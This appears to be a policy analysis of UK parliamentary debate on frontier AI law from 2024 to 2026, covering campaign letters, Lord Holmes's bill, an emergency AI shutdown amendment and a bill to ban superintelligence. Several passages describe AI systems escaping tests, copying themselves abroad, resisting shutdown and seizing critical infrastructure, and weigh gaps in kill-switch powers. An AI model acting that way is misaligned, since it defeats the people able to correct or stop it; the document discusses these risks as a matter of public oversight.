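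Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, opposed a one-sided moratorium outright. Markham argued that nuclear weapons have spread even though they need enormous plants that other countries can see. Superintelligence would be easier to build in secret, he said, so a pause in the West might hand the lead to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Lord Goldsmith had argued the opposite in Fairfax's debate, saying that the most advanced models depend on scarce chips and vast data centres, which governments could monitor and perhaps fit with emergency shutdown mechanisms. Goldsmith's description better fits how companies build frontier models now, though Markham's would become more persuasive if developers learned to build them with far less computing power.

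Clement-Jones objected to the government's approach of regulating AI at the point of use. He said this cannot work for a system more intelligent than its regulator, because people will have lost control of it by then. He also reminded ministers that they had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced "neither consultation nor draft legislation".

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in the technology and business departments, closed the debate. She said the government was ready to take further action, but that she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation ahead of parliamentary announcements". She praised AISI, which had tested more than 30 models, and described Britain's efforts at the United Nations and the Council of Europe. She did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium.

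Peers and MPs followed up with questions. On 3 February Baroness Berger, who later led the ControlAI campaign in public, asked when ministers expected superintelligence to arrive. Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leong added that the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). This was a step back from 2024, when Labour told voters that binding rules for frontier developers were necessary. Later in February, ministers were asked in writing how the technology department defined loss of control, and whether other departments used the same definition. In an answer published on 5 March, Narayan wrote that models might behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously (Parallel Parliament,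 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Lord Holmes's bill and the debate of June 2026

Holmes has spent several years on a broader law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would set up an authority to coordinate the existing regulators, write general principles such as transparency and fairness into law, and require businesses that use AI to appoint an officer responsible for it. It would therefore apply to a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications as well as to OpenAI.

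Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords in November 2023, under the Conservatives. The UK Parliament website shows that peers from several parties spoke on it. The House passed it in May 2024, but the general election came before MPs could consider it. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026.

The bill stalled because neither government wanted it. Holmes instead tabled a set of AI amendments to the Employment Rights Bill, and told the Lords during debates on that bill that Labour ministers had refused general AI legislation from the outset and preferred to work sector by sector. Tarassenko's shorter bill to make AISI an independent statutory body also stalled, because it was not drawn in the ballot that decides which peers' bills get time.

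Holmes raised the subject again on 4 June 2026, three weeks after a King's Speech that did not mention AI, in a short debate on the case for a general AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer and ControlAI supporter, asked why ministers had dropped the promised frontier AI law for "a weaker approach". Clement-Jones called the promise "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked when the consultation would begin and whether the government would consider rules for developers as well as users.

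Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from the public because of its dangerous abilities and had let AISI test it. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, took this as proof that companies have commercial reasons to be careful. He argued that more red tape would protect rich firms that can afford compliance departments from smaller rivals. Watson thought it proved only that one company had been careful, and warned that the next might be greedier. Both argue from a single case, but Watson's argument depends on it much less, because a law is meant for companies that do not volunteer. Tarassenko pointed out that the arrangement also depends on the government, since a future one could close AISI overnight.

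Lord Rees of Ludlow, who has no party, worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about the failure or sabotage of power grids and other networks. He doubted that regulation could do much about criminals. Harding did not want emergency legislation. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, favoured a short act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, without creating a new AI regulator.

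Lloyd replied at length without saying what had happened to the promise. Harper noticed and, with seven minutes left, asked her why the government had abandoned its "original commitment to legislate for a cross-sector approach". Lloyd answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators know their own sectors best.

Harper's question made this easier for Lloyd than it should have been. The manifesto promised rules for a few developers and did not mention a cross-sector law. Lloyd's answer is a reasonable argument against Holmes's bill, because the medicines regulator probably understands medical AI better than a new authority would. But it is a poor argument against a frontier law, since no sector regulator oversees how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model. Holmes came close to this point by asking what happens in a field "with no competent regulator". However, supporters of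 an AI law asked for several different laws in the same hour, which let Lloyd choose the one she preferred to discuss.

### When other harms came first

In the Commons on 20 May 2026, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments made through AISI were still enough, given warnings that AI might threaten human existence. The minister cited rules that apply when AI is used and new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary proceedings. Neither places any duty on a company while it is developing a frontier model.

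Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP, opened another Westminster Hall debate on AI on 8 July, as Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026) records. He had signed the ControlAI statement, and in the December debate had complained that a few companies were deciding humanity's future behind closed doors. His opening speech in July was about AI's effect on society and did not mention the frontier bill.

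Duncan-Jordan's main concern was who would gain from AI. He cited research by New Contract, a campaign for workers, in which seven in ten workers worried about their jobs and only 7% of people expected society to share the benefits fairly. He argued that the tax system makes matters worse because it taxes wages more heavily than capital, which rewards firms for replacing staff with machines. He asked for a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers, a wider and higher digital services tax, and a legal right for employees to negotiate over how their employer introduces AI. He also wanted communities to receive a share of the value from data centres built near them. Mohamed, who had opened the December debate, intervened to ask whether dependence on a few foreign technology companies threatened national security. Jobs and tax affect far more constituents directly than the testing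 of frontier models does, and Duncan-Jordan's speech shows how easily they can take over a debate on AI, even one led by a supporter of the frontier law.

On 16 July, four days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, a peer asked about AI legislation again. The minister referred to AISI and to the planned bill on regulation and growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After Burnham appointed his cabinet, PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in Parliament's magazine, *The House*, proposed a bigger task for him than keeping the manifesto promise.

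## Letters and public calls from researchers, civil society and AI companies

Few of the letters about AI that ministers received from outside Parliament asked for the frontier bill. Between 2024 and 2026, rights groups, trade unions and artists wrote mostly about policing, work, copyright and the power of American technology companies. Research institutes asked for the bill more directly, in statements and reports. A letter to Google DeepMind gave campaigners some of their best evidence for binding rules, although it did not mention a new law.

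### Requests for the bill itself

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the effects of AI and data on society, put out a statement on the day of the King's Speech in July 2024. Its director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed the plan to keep the manifesto promise and asked ministers to "bring forward a Bill as soon as is practicable".

The institute was still hopeful a year later. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* that the institute thought ministers could publish a draft bill in April or May 2026 if they began a consultation in late October 2025. October passed without a consultation. In December, Parker (2025), the institute's associate director, quoted the manifesto in *Great (public) expectations* and complained that Labour had proposed no bill in eighteen months.

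Parker argued that ministers had misread the public, and cited the institute's survey of 1,928 UK adults. In it, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they have proved them safe, "even if this slows things down", and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. This is somewhat firmer evidence than ControlAI's poll because these questions mentioned a downside. But people tend to agree with statements in polls, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a delay in general.

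The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, published a report recommending a narrow bill on frontier safety that would build on the companies' voluntary commitments and come into force in stages. Parliament would leave most technical details, such as which models the law covers and how developers report their tests, to expert bodies that could update them. The institute opposed giving AISI regulatory powers because that would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies might well share less with a regulator that could punish them. Sarah Olney and the LabourList writer, who also supported a frontier law, wanted AISI to have those powers.

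AI researchers do not seem to have sent British ministers a large joint letter asking for the bill. On 13 July 2026, a week before Andy Burnham became prime minister, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, technology executives and Nobel laureates published a short statement. They warned governments and businesses everywhere to prepare for an economic upheaval, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), but the statement did not concern the British bill. In August one AI policy researcher, Ritchie, asked Burnham to keep the promise in a newsletter article, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, and called for rules for the companies that train the models as well as the businesses that use them.

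In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher resigned and another, Evan Hubinger, warned that the company did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. The warnings prompted Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former chief secretary to the prime minister, to write to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, asking for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that the government answered the researchers' warnings by saying that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and that no country could deal with the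 risks alone.

### PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind

In May 2024 Google and other leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deploying them, and to take account of tests by independent evaluators "as appropriate". They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Under paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing the risks.

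Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It called the release experimental and published no safety report with it. Two weeks later, it had still not published a model card, a document setting out a model's abilities, limits and test results. Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI had tested the model, as it had tested earlier versions of Gemini, and Google did not address the question in its statement. Google published a model card within about a month of the release, but the card contained no substantial detail about outside tests.

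On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, the head of Google DeepMind. The group called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to say when it will publish safety reports on future models, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each one, with dates.

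Sixty-three parliamentarians signed the published letter, though TIME, which saw it first, counted 60. Four civil society organisations also supported it. Only 14 of the signatories were MPs. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds, and 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The MPs included every Green and Plaid Cymru member, three from Labour, two elected as Conservatives, and Iqbal Mohamed, who later opened the December 2025 debate with PauseAI's help. PauseAI's volunteers had gathered support by emailing their own MPs. The small number of MPs fits ControlAI's experience that constituents' emails recruit far fewer MPs than meetings do.

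Google DeepMind denied that it had broken its public commitments. It said it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the British government's AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But it told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release on 25 March.

The commitments did not require Google to give AISI every model in advance, because the words "as appropriate" let it choose its evaluators. The complaint that Google broke paragraph VIII is stronger. The phrase "if at all" allowed a company to forgo outside testers, but the company still had to disclose whether it had used any, and for weeks Google did not say. Google could reply that the text set no deadline and that it meant to publish more after the experimental stage. PauseAI's objection to that defence is persuasive, because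 calling the model experimental does not reduce the harm it could do.

The letter asked Google DeepMind to change its behaviour and asked nothing of ministers. Campaigners for a law used the episode to support their case because nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. A statute could define deployment and set a deadline for the safety report, and a regulator could fine a company that missed it. Lord Browne of Ladyton warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron said voluntary promises work only if the public can see who has tested a model and when.

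In a parliamentary question in January 2026, the government was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release. According to the question, Google DeepMind had done so with its next major model, Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Westminster Brief. His answer left Parliament unable to check whether the other companies had done the same. Gemini 3 is weak evidence for defenders of the voluntary system who argue that public criticism works, because Google had also shared models with AISI before anyone criticised it.

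### Letters about policing, work and copyright

On 26 July 2024, the day Peter Kyle said the government was still committed to AI legislation, 17 groups wrote to the home secretary, Yvette Cooper. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, coordinated the letter. The signatories included Liberty and the Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank. The groups quoted the King's Speech promise of rules for the most powerful models and asked ministers to prioritise people's rights, especially in policing.

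The groups wanted to ban biometric surveillance and predictive policing, which uses software and past data to estimate who will commit a crime or where. For other police systems, they wanted a public register, independent checks and a right to have a person review any decision, as Statewatch's *UK artificial intelligence rules must protect rights* (2024) sets out. The promised bill would have done little of this, because police can run predictive software on fairly simple statistics, without a frontier model.

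Later letters from rights groups opposed a bill that ministers had introduced, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and did not address the promised frontier law. The bill loosened the rules on decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Peter Kyle* records that civil society organisations, unions and academics wrote to Kyle about the bill in December 2024. The letter, which Open Rights Group (2024) also published in full, cited the exam results that an algorithm assigned to English school pupils in 2020. The groups argued that people can challenge such decisions under the existing law but could lose that right under the bill.

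In April 2025 more than 30 organisations and experts wrote to Cooper and Kyle about the same bill, this time because it would let the police make automated decisions about suspects and victims (Big Brother Watch, *Rights groups and academics warn Home Secretary of law enforcement risks*, 2025). Parliament passed the bill that June and kept the looser rules. The rights groups had spent much of Labour's first year defending existing protections, which left them less time to ask for new ones.

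The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 47 member unions represent 5.3 million people, asked for a separate law on AI and employment. After studying AI at work for four years, it published a model bill drafted with specialist lawyers and a Cambridge University research centre. The TUC said that employers as well as workers needed the certainty of regulation. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), its evidence to a Commons committee in July 2026, asked the government to put the bill's provisions into law. Employers would have to assess the effects of an AI system before using it on staff, and a person would have to oversee high-risk decisions such as dismissals.

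The TUC's evidence included a study of Uber by Oxford University researchers. Uber began setting fares and drivers' pay by algorithm in 2023, and drivers' average hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, while Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. A rule about testing frontier models would not help these drivers, because the harm comes from how Uber uses a fairly ordinary system.

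In *Motion 63 AI*, its motion for the TUC's 2026 congress, Artists' Union England complained about the government's "continued delay in introducing a bill to regulate AI". The motion's instructions to the TUC's leaders covered copyright, labels on AI-generated work, lost jobs, data centres and international agreements, but did not include lobbying for the bill.

Burnham received similar letters as he came to power. An *Open letter to Andy Burnham* (2026), dated 28 June, accused Labour of siding with technology companies that had used artists' work without permission to train AI models. In July ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression group, and 15 other organisations congratulated Burnham on becoming prime minister and asked him to reduce the country's dependence on a few American firms. They said Microsoft and Amazon together controlled more than three-quarters of the British cloud computing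 market. They wanted tougher competition enforcement, environmental conditions on AI data centres and an end to the health service's contract with the data company Palantir. Neither letter called for the frontier bill.

### A narrow law or a wide one

Supporters of a narrow law argue that the gravest dangers arise while a few companies develop their models. Thousands of businesses may build products on one model and inherit any serious fault that only its developer can correct. Ritchie compared AI companies with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Light regulation of the banks looked good for growth until their risks nearly brought down the economy. On this view, the faster Britain adopts AI, the more it needs to be sure of the underlying models.

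A narrow law also has practical advantages because it would apply to very few companies. The government could enforce it with a small expert staff, and most British businesses would have no new forms to fill in. ControlAI asks for a "surgical AI Bill", a phrase likely to reassure politicians who worry about the cost of regulation.

Supporters of a wide law point to people whom AI is already harming. At an event Lord Holmes hosted in March 2026, Gaia Marcus said dealing with these harms one by one risked a "whack-a-mole approach". Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos called for binding rules, based on human rights, for government bodies and companies in every sector. Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* reported that both saw such a law as a way to win public trust. Holmes (2026) called AISI's change of name unhelpful in the one-page briefing for the event.

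Support also came from business at the same event. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents about 20,000 company directors and senior managers, said the government was urging firms to adopt AI quickly while leaving them responsible if it went wrong. Firms could not tell who would be liable for damage or what good practice was. Large firms can pay lawyers to work this out, but small ones often cannot. "Businesses don't fear regulation," Young said. "They fear uncertainty." This weakens the usual argument that a wide law would be bad for business, though Young's members wanted clarity and might not welcome every duty that Demos or the TUC proposed.

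Other critics thought the promise of a frontier law had distracted from human rights. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had made a commitment about frontier models but had published an AI plan with "little action on mitigating AI risks and no mention of human rights", according to a transcript on the UK Parliament website. A petition on the same website for a general AI law had only 36 signatures in June 2026, and the government does not have to respond to petitions with fewer than 10,000.

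Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. In practice, the two problems can overlap. AI agents' attacks on government websites in autumn 2026, for example, were a present harm from frontier systems. Parker observed that public bodies cannot properly examine the models they buy. A frontier law that made developers publish their test results would help a hospital choose an AI system and could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

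The two laws still compete for ministers' attention and parliamentary time. The narrow one is closer to what Labour promised and probably easier to draft. More organisations support the wide one, but they want different things, and a bill covering policing, pay, copyright and superintelligence could take years.

At a conference on extreme risk in Parliament on 7 September 2026, researchers and parliamentarians asked for a licensing system for advanced AI, safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a statutory footing for AISI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

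Licensing is the most demanding of these ideas. A developer would need permission before doing certain work, so the state could stop a project without first proving that it had caused harm. If AISI decided who gets a licence, it would become a regulator, which the Tony Blair Institute did not want. Four days after the conference, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Burnham to back the superintelligence bill.

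### OpenAI's call for regulation

At the Labour Party conference in September 2024, soon after Labour took office, OpenAI's head of UK policy, Brittany Smith, said the company was "in favour of legislation" that would encourage safety and control the effects of models on society. She also asked ministers to be clearer about the safety practices they preferred, as UKTN's *OpenAI ‘in favour’ of UK AI legislation, policy chief says* (2024) reported.

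OpenAI made its most forceful appeal two years later, to American politicians. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules under which a company's duties would depend on what its models can do. The strictest rules would apply to only a few developers, which resembles Labour's promise, but Lehane was not asking for a British bill.

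At a session in Parliament the following month, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged British parliamentarians to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarised a report in *Wired*. Whistleblowers and safety experts also attended. Two of the companies that the promised law would bind now appeared to be asking for regulation, which made it harder to argue that a frontier law would drive the leading developers away.

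Critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that rich frontier laboratories already did everything on OpenAI's list. Such a rule places little burden on the leaders and may hold back a smaller rival. In August, OpenAI had also asked California to toughen an AI safety law that the company had originally opposed. OpenAI said it wanted to raise standards across the industry, but an expert told Fortune (2026) that safety might be only part of the reason.

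The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found a similar problem in OpenAI's proposed framework for the United States. The framework covered pre-emption, under which a national law overrides state laws, in the most detail. It covered in much less detail how to measure dangerous abilities, where to set the thresholds and who would assess the models, although the rest of the framework depended on these decisions.

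Some of these suspicions apply less to Britain, which has no state AI laws for a national law to override. A law covering only a handful of developers would also spare most small firms, so Lord Young of Acton's warning that red tape protects rich companies applies more to a wide law than to the promised one. But a growing competitor would have to comply in full as soon as its models crossed the threshold. Ministers could also claim to have kept their promise by writing the companies' existing practices into an act, which would change very little. A company's support for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept. Support for a regulator that could delay its next model would be much better evidence, because the company would have something to lose.

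## The 2026 amendment for emergency powers to shut down AI systems

Because there was no frontier AI bill to amend, campaigners turned to a government bill already in Parliament. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would have let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. MPs debated it in June but did not vote on it, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

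### Why campaigners chose a cyber-security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, to protect their computer systems and report serious attacks. It extends them to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' IT, and lets ministers give orders to regulated organisations when national security is at risk. Before the bill, the 2018 regulations were the country's only cross-sector cyber-security rules, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*.

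An amendment must fit the subject of its bill, and a clause about AI emergencies could do so because companies train and run AI models in data centres. The bill also had government time, and ministers carried it over into the new session in May 2026, so any clause that MPs and peers added would very probably become law.

Other parliamentarians also proposed AI amendments to the bill. In February Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesperson, proposed that organisations should say if an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Another amendment would have required technical details of incidents involving AI to be sent to AISI within 72 hours (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). On 20 May an MP asked whether the government would change the bill in response to the risks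 from models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the bill already covered data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

### What the clause would do

The main power in the shutdown amendment, NC12, would go to "the Secretary of State", the legal term for any of the senior ministers who hold that title. When Sobel tabled it, the minister responsible for the bill was the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* provides that regulations "may confer" the power, so ministers would have to write those regulations first, and a government that disliked the idea could choose not to write them.

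The minister could act only in an "AI security or operational emergency". That requires reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised a computer system covered by the bill, that an AI system in a data centre caused the problem or contributed to it, and that the result is a "catastrophic risk". The AI could have acted by itself or on a person's instructions. A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to lead to one of three harms:

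- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- serious damage to the country's national security, defence or intelligence work
- severe harm to human life on a large scale

In such an emergency, the minister could order a shutdown of the AI system or the whole data centre. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House.

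Much of the clause concerns preparation. The regulations would require data centres that train or run AI to install any equipment they need for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and fix the cause before reopening. Breaking these rules would be a crime. If the minister reasonably suspected an offence, officials could close the building or turn off the systems. The operator could ask the High Court to reverse the decision or award compensation.

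The clause would also require a report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, even if ministers never wrote the regulations. The report would have to cover hostile uses of AI, AI systems' ability to carry out cyber-attacks on their own, and work towards any AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The clause gives "superintelligent AI" as an example of such a system.

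ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents those words as a definition of superintelligence and suggests it could be the first in any law. That reading is generous, since the words only set a topic for a report. Nobody would gain a power or owe a duty because a system met the description. Campaigners could still have quoted the words when asking Parliament to legislate on superintelligence itself.

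### An emergency worked through

Suppose an American company runs an AI agent from a data centre near London, and thousands of British businesses use it. The agent starts breaking into the control systems of electricity networks, and the company's engineers cannot stop it. If ministers had already made the regulations, all the conditions would be met, because the agent has compromised an essential service and is available to many people in Britain, and widespread power cuts are likely.

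The minister would tell the data centre's operator to turn off the agent. If the operator could not separate it from everything else in the building, the minister could have the whole site shut down, along with any hospital records or payment systems it hosted. Parliament would receive a report within a week.

The bill extends to the whole of the UK, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) notes, but if the same agent ran in Virginia, a British minister could not make the data centre there switch off its machines. British companies could disconnect from the agent, but it could still attack them over the internet. An agent that started in London could also copy itself to rented computers abroad before the shutdown. Since American companies run many of the leading models largely from the United States, the clause would be least useful against some of the systems that most worry its supporters.

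The amendment also has a gap within the UK, because it applies only to AI that is available to "a substantial number of individuals" there or to organisations that provide essential services. Sobel had told MPs on 2 June that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But a company could train a dangerous model in Britain and test it privately without meeting the availability condition. The data centre would need to have shutdown equipment ready, but the minister would have no clear right to order its use. AI agents escaped from several companies' tests later in 2026, so intervening only once a model is widely available may be too late.

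### The sponsors and ControlAI's part

Eleven other MPs signed Sobel's amendment. Seven were Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. McDonnell and Swayne are at opposite ends of the political spectrum in the Commons. Freeman, a former science minister, was not on ControlAI's public list of supporters, so the amendment attracted at least one Conservative who had apparently not backed the group's statement.

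ControlAI says it worked with Sobel to propose the clause. The passage on superintelligence closely follows the definition that ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, gave in an interview the year before, which suggests that the group helped with the wording as well as the publicity. Computer Weekly called the proposal an AI "kill switch", a phrase Sobel also used.

Many MPs found an emergency power easier to support than a ban on superintelligence, because it would leave companies free to build what they liked until something went badly wrong. For the same reason, it would not have kept Labour's promise. Most of the new duties would fall on data centre owners, and the companies developing the most powerful models would not have to test them, publish anything or ask permission.

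### The Commons debate of 16 June 2026

Sobel presented the clause as a safeguard for when other defences had failed. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he cited a 2024 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 11,000 hospital outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He said AI had advanced quickly since then and gave Mythos as an example. The attack shows how much damage criminals can do to an essential service, but it is weak evidence for this power because turning off an AI system would not have stopped it.

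Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported Sobel. Ward pointed out that the Trump administration, which is not known for regulating technology companies, had just restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds. She compared AI with social media, which governments were finding hard to control after leaving it alone for more than a decade. Ward asked how else the government would make sure that it could switch off a dangerous system if Narayan would not accept the clause. Luke Myer, also Labour, backed last-resort powers too. A cyber-attack in 2020 had left about 135,000 people in his area without online council services.

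Narayan replied that the bill already gave ministers the powers they needed. They could direct a regulated organisation when a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. Such an order could require it to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He said he shared the two MPs' concerns and encouraged them to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risk. Sobel asked for a meeting with Ward present, and Narayan agreed.

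Sobel had already said that he would not push for a vote, which he would almost certainly have lost. The government won the votes on two opposition amendments that afternoon by majorities of 178 and 107, and Sobel voted with it on the first (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). His decision avoided a heavy defeat and spared Labour sponsors from rebelling, but it also meant that no MP had to take a recorded position on the clause. The bill went to the Lords the next day (MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026)).

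### Objections and replies

Narayan's argument that the power already exists is fairly strong. The government's version goes further than Sobel's in one respect, because ministers can act on a threat to national security without waiting for a catastrophic risk. It also undermines Sobel's claim of 2 June that there was "no big red button". But Narayan's example was an organisation that stops using a model, and he did not say whether a minister could close an entire data centre. He also did not answer the point about preparation. A legal power to order a shutdown is of little use if the operator has never worked out how to do so safely, and his reply mentioned no duty to install equipment or rehearse.

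The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in a grave emergency, could also make the clause unnecessary. Sobel himself cited the Act as a precedent for strong powers with safeguards. The best argument for a separate AI clause is again about timing, since ministers cannot use emergency regulations to make data centres prepare years in advance.

Sobel said that operators would need only a small initial investment, that this would affect a handful of data centres, and that some already had the equipment, but he gave no cost estimate. The number of sites could be much larger, because the clause's definition of an AI system covers most machine learning, which customers of many commercial data centres use. Ministers could have limited the duties to the biggest AI sites when they wrote the regulations. Even a wider scheme might cost much less than a serious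 attack. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, said in the same debate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion.

A shutdown could cost far more than preparing for one. Many unrelated services may depend on one data centre, so a mistaken order could cause the disruption the clause is meant to prevent. The high threshold, the option of turning off only the AI system and the report to Parliament all reduce this risk. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received an order could also go to the High Court immediately, but the text gives that right expressly only when officials intervene over a suspected offence.

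MPs also worried during the debate that foreign manufacturers might hide kill switches in buses and other connected equipment. A shutdown mechanism in a data centre could attract attackers too, who might try to trigger it or forge a minister's order. Under Sobel's clause, the operator would normally carry out the shutdown, which is safer than a remote switch in Whitehall, but the secure line to the minister would need to be very well protected.

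### The bill in the House of Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had often pressed ministers on the manifesto promise, took up the idea in the Lords. He proposed emergency powers over AI systems and data centres and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that ControlAI supported both him and Sobel. Clement-Jones also proposed a new section on AISI's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers", which would have put one of the campaigners' main aims for a frontier law into the cyber bill.

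Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch was necessary but solved only half the problem, because Britain relies heavily on foreign technology firms. He recommended that the government buy more from British suppliers, which would benefit Civo. Still, he was right that a power over British data centres does little about services that run elsewhere.

Ministers proposed their own answer to part of that problem in amendments on "vendor-related directions", listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September. A minister could order an organisation that provides or supports an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if the product might endanger national security, wherever the supplier is based. In the Virginia example, a minister could therefore make British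 electricity companies disconnect from the agent, but the agent itself would keep running.

These amendments apply to any technology, not just AI. They do not require shutdown exercises or regular reports on superintelligence, and ministers could keep an order secret if national security required it. But the government could use them before any attack, and against a much less serious risk than Sobel's clause required. The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026, when ministers tabled a further clause on AI companies.

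## The bill to ban superintelligence and the letter to Andy Burnham

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ten minute rule bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. The bill went further than his shutdown amendment, which would have let companies build any AI they liked until it caused an emergency. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government said it would not back the bill, which was far down the queue for debating time.

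### Sobel's argument

Sobel had announced the bill in July, in the article for *The House* (published on PoliticsHome) that urged Britain to lead a global ban. He wrote that a kill switch was necessary but had limits, because a superintelligent system would be more capable than the engineers and security services trying to contain it. He argued that if a company built one with anything like today's methods, nobody would control it, and it would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, as saying that the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet.

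This argument is meant to remove the reason for racing. A government that sees superintelligence as a weapon will want to get it before its rivals, but it gains nothing by being first to build a system that obeys nobody. The argument depends on nobody learning to control such systems. If a company found a reliable way to do so, its host country would have more reason to race than before.

Sobel spoke in the Commons on a Tuesday, after an urgent question about the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). He praised AI's benefits for science and medicine but said superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons. He said it could copy itself, resist attempts to shut it down and seize control of critical infrastructure. He told MPs that the country needed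 to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. A Labour MP is unlikely to have used that phrase by accident, and it presented the ban as a matter of national sovereignty rather than a restraint on business.

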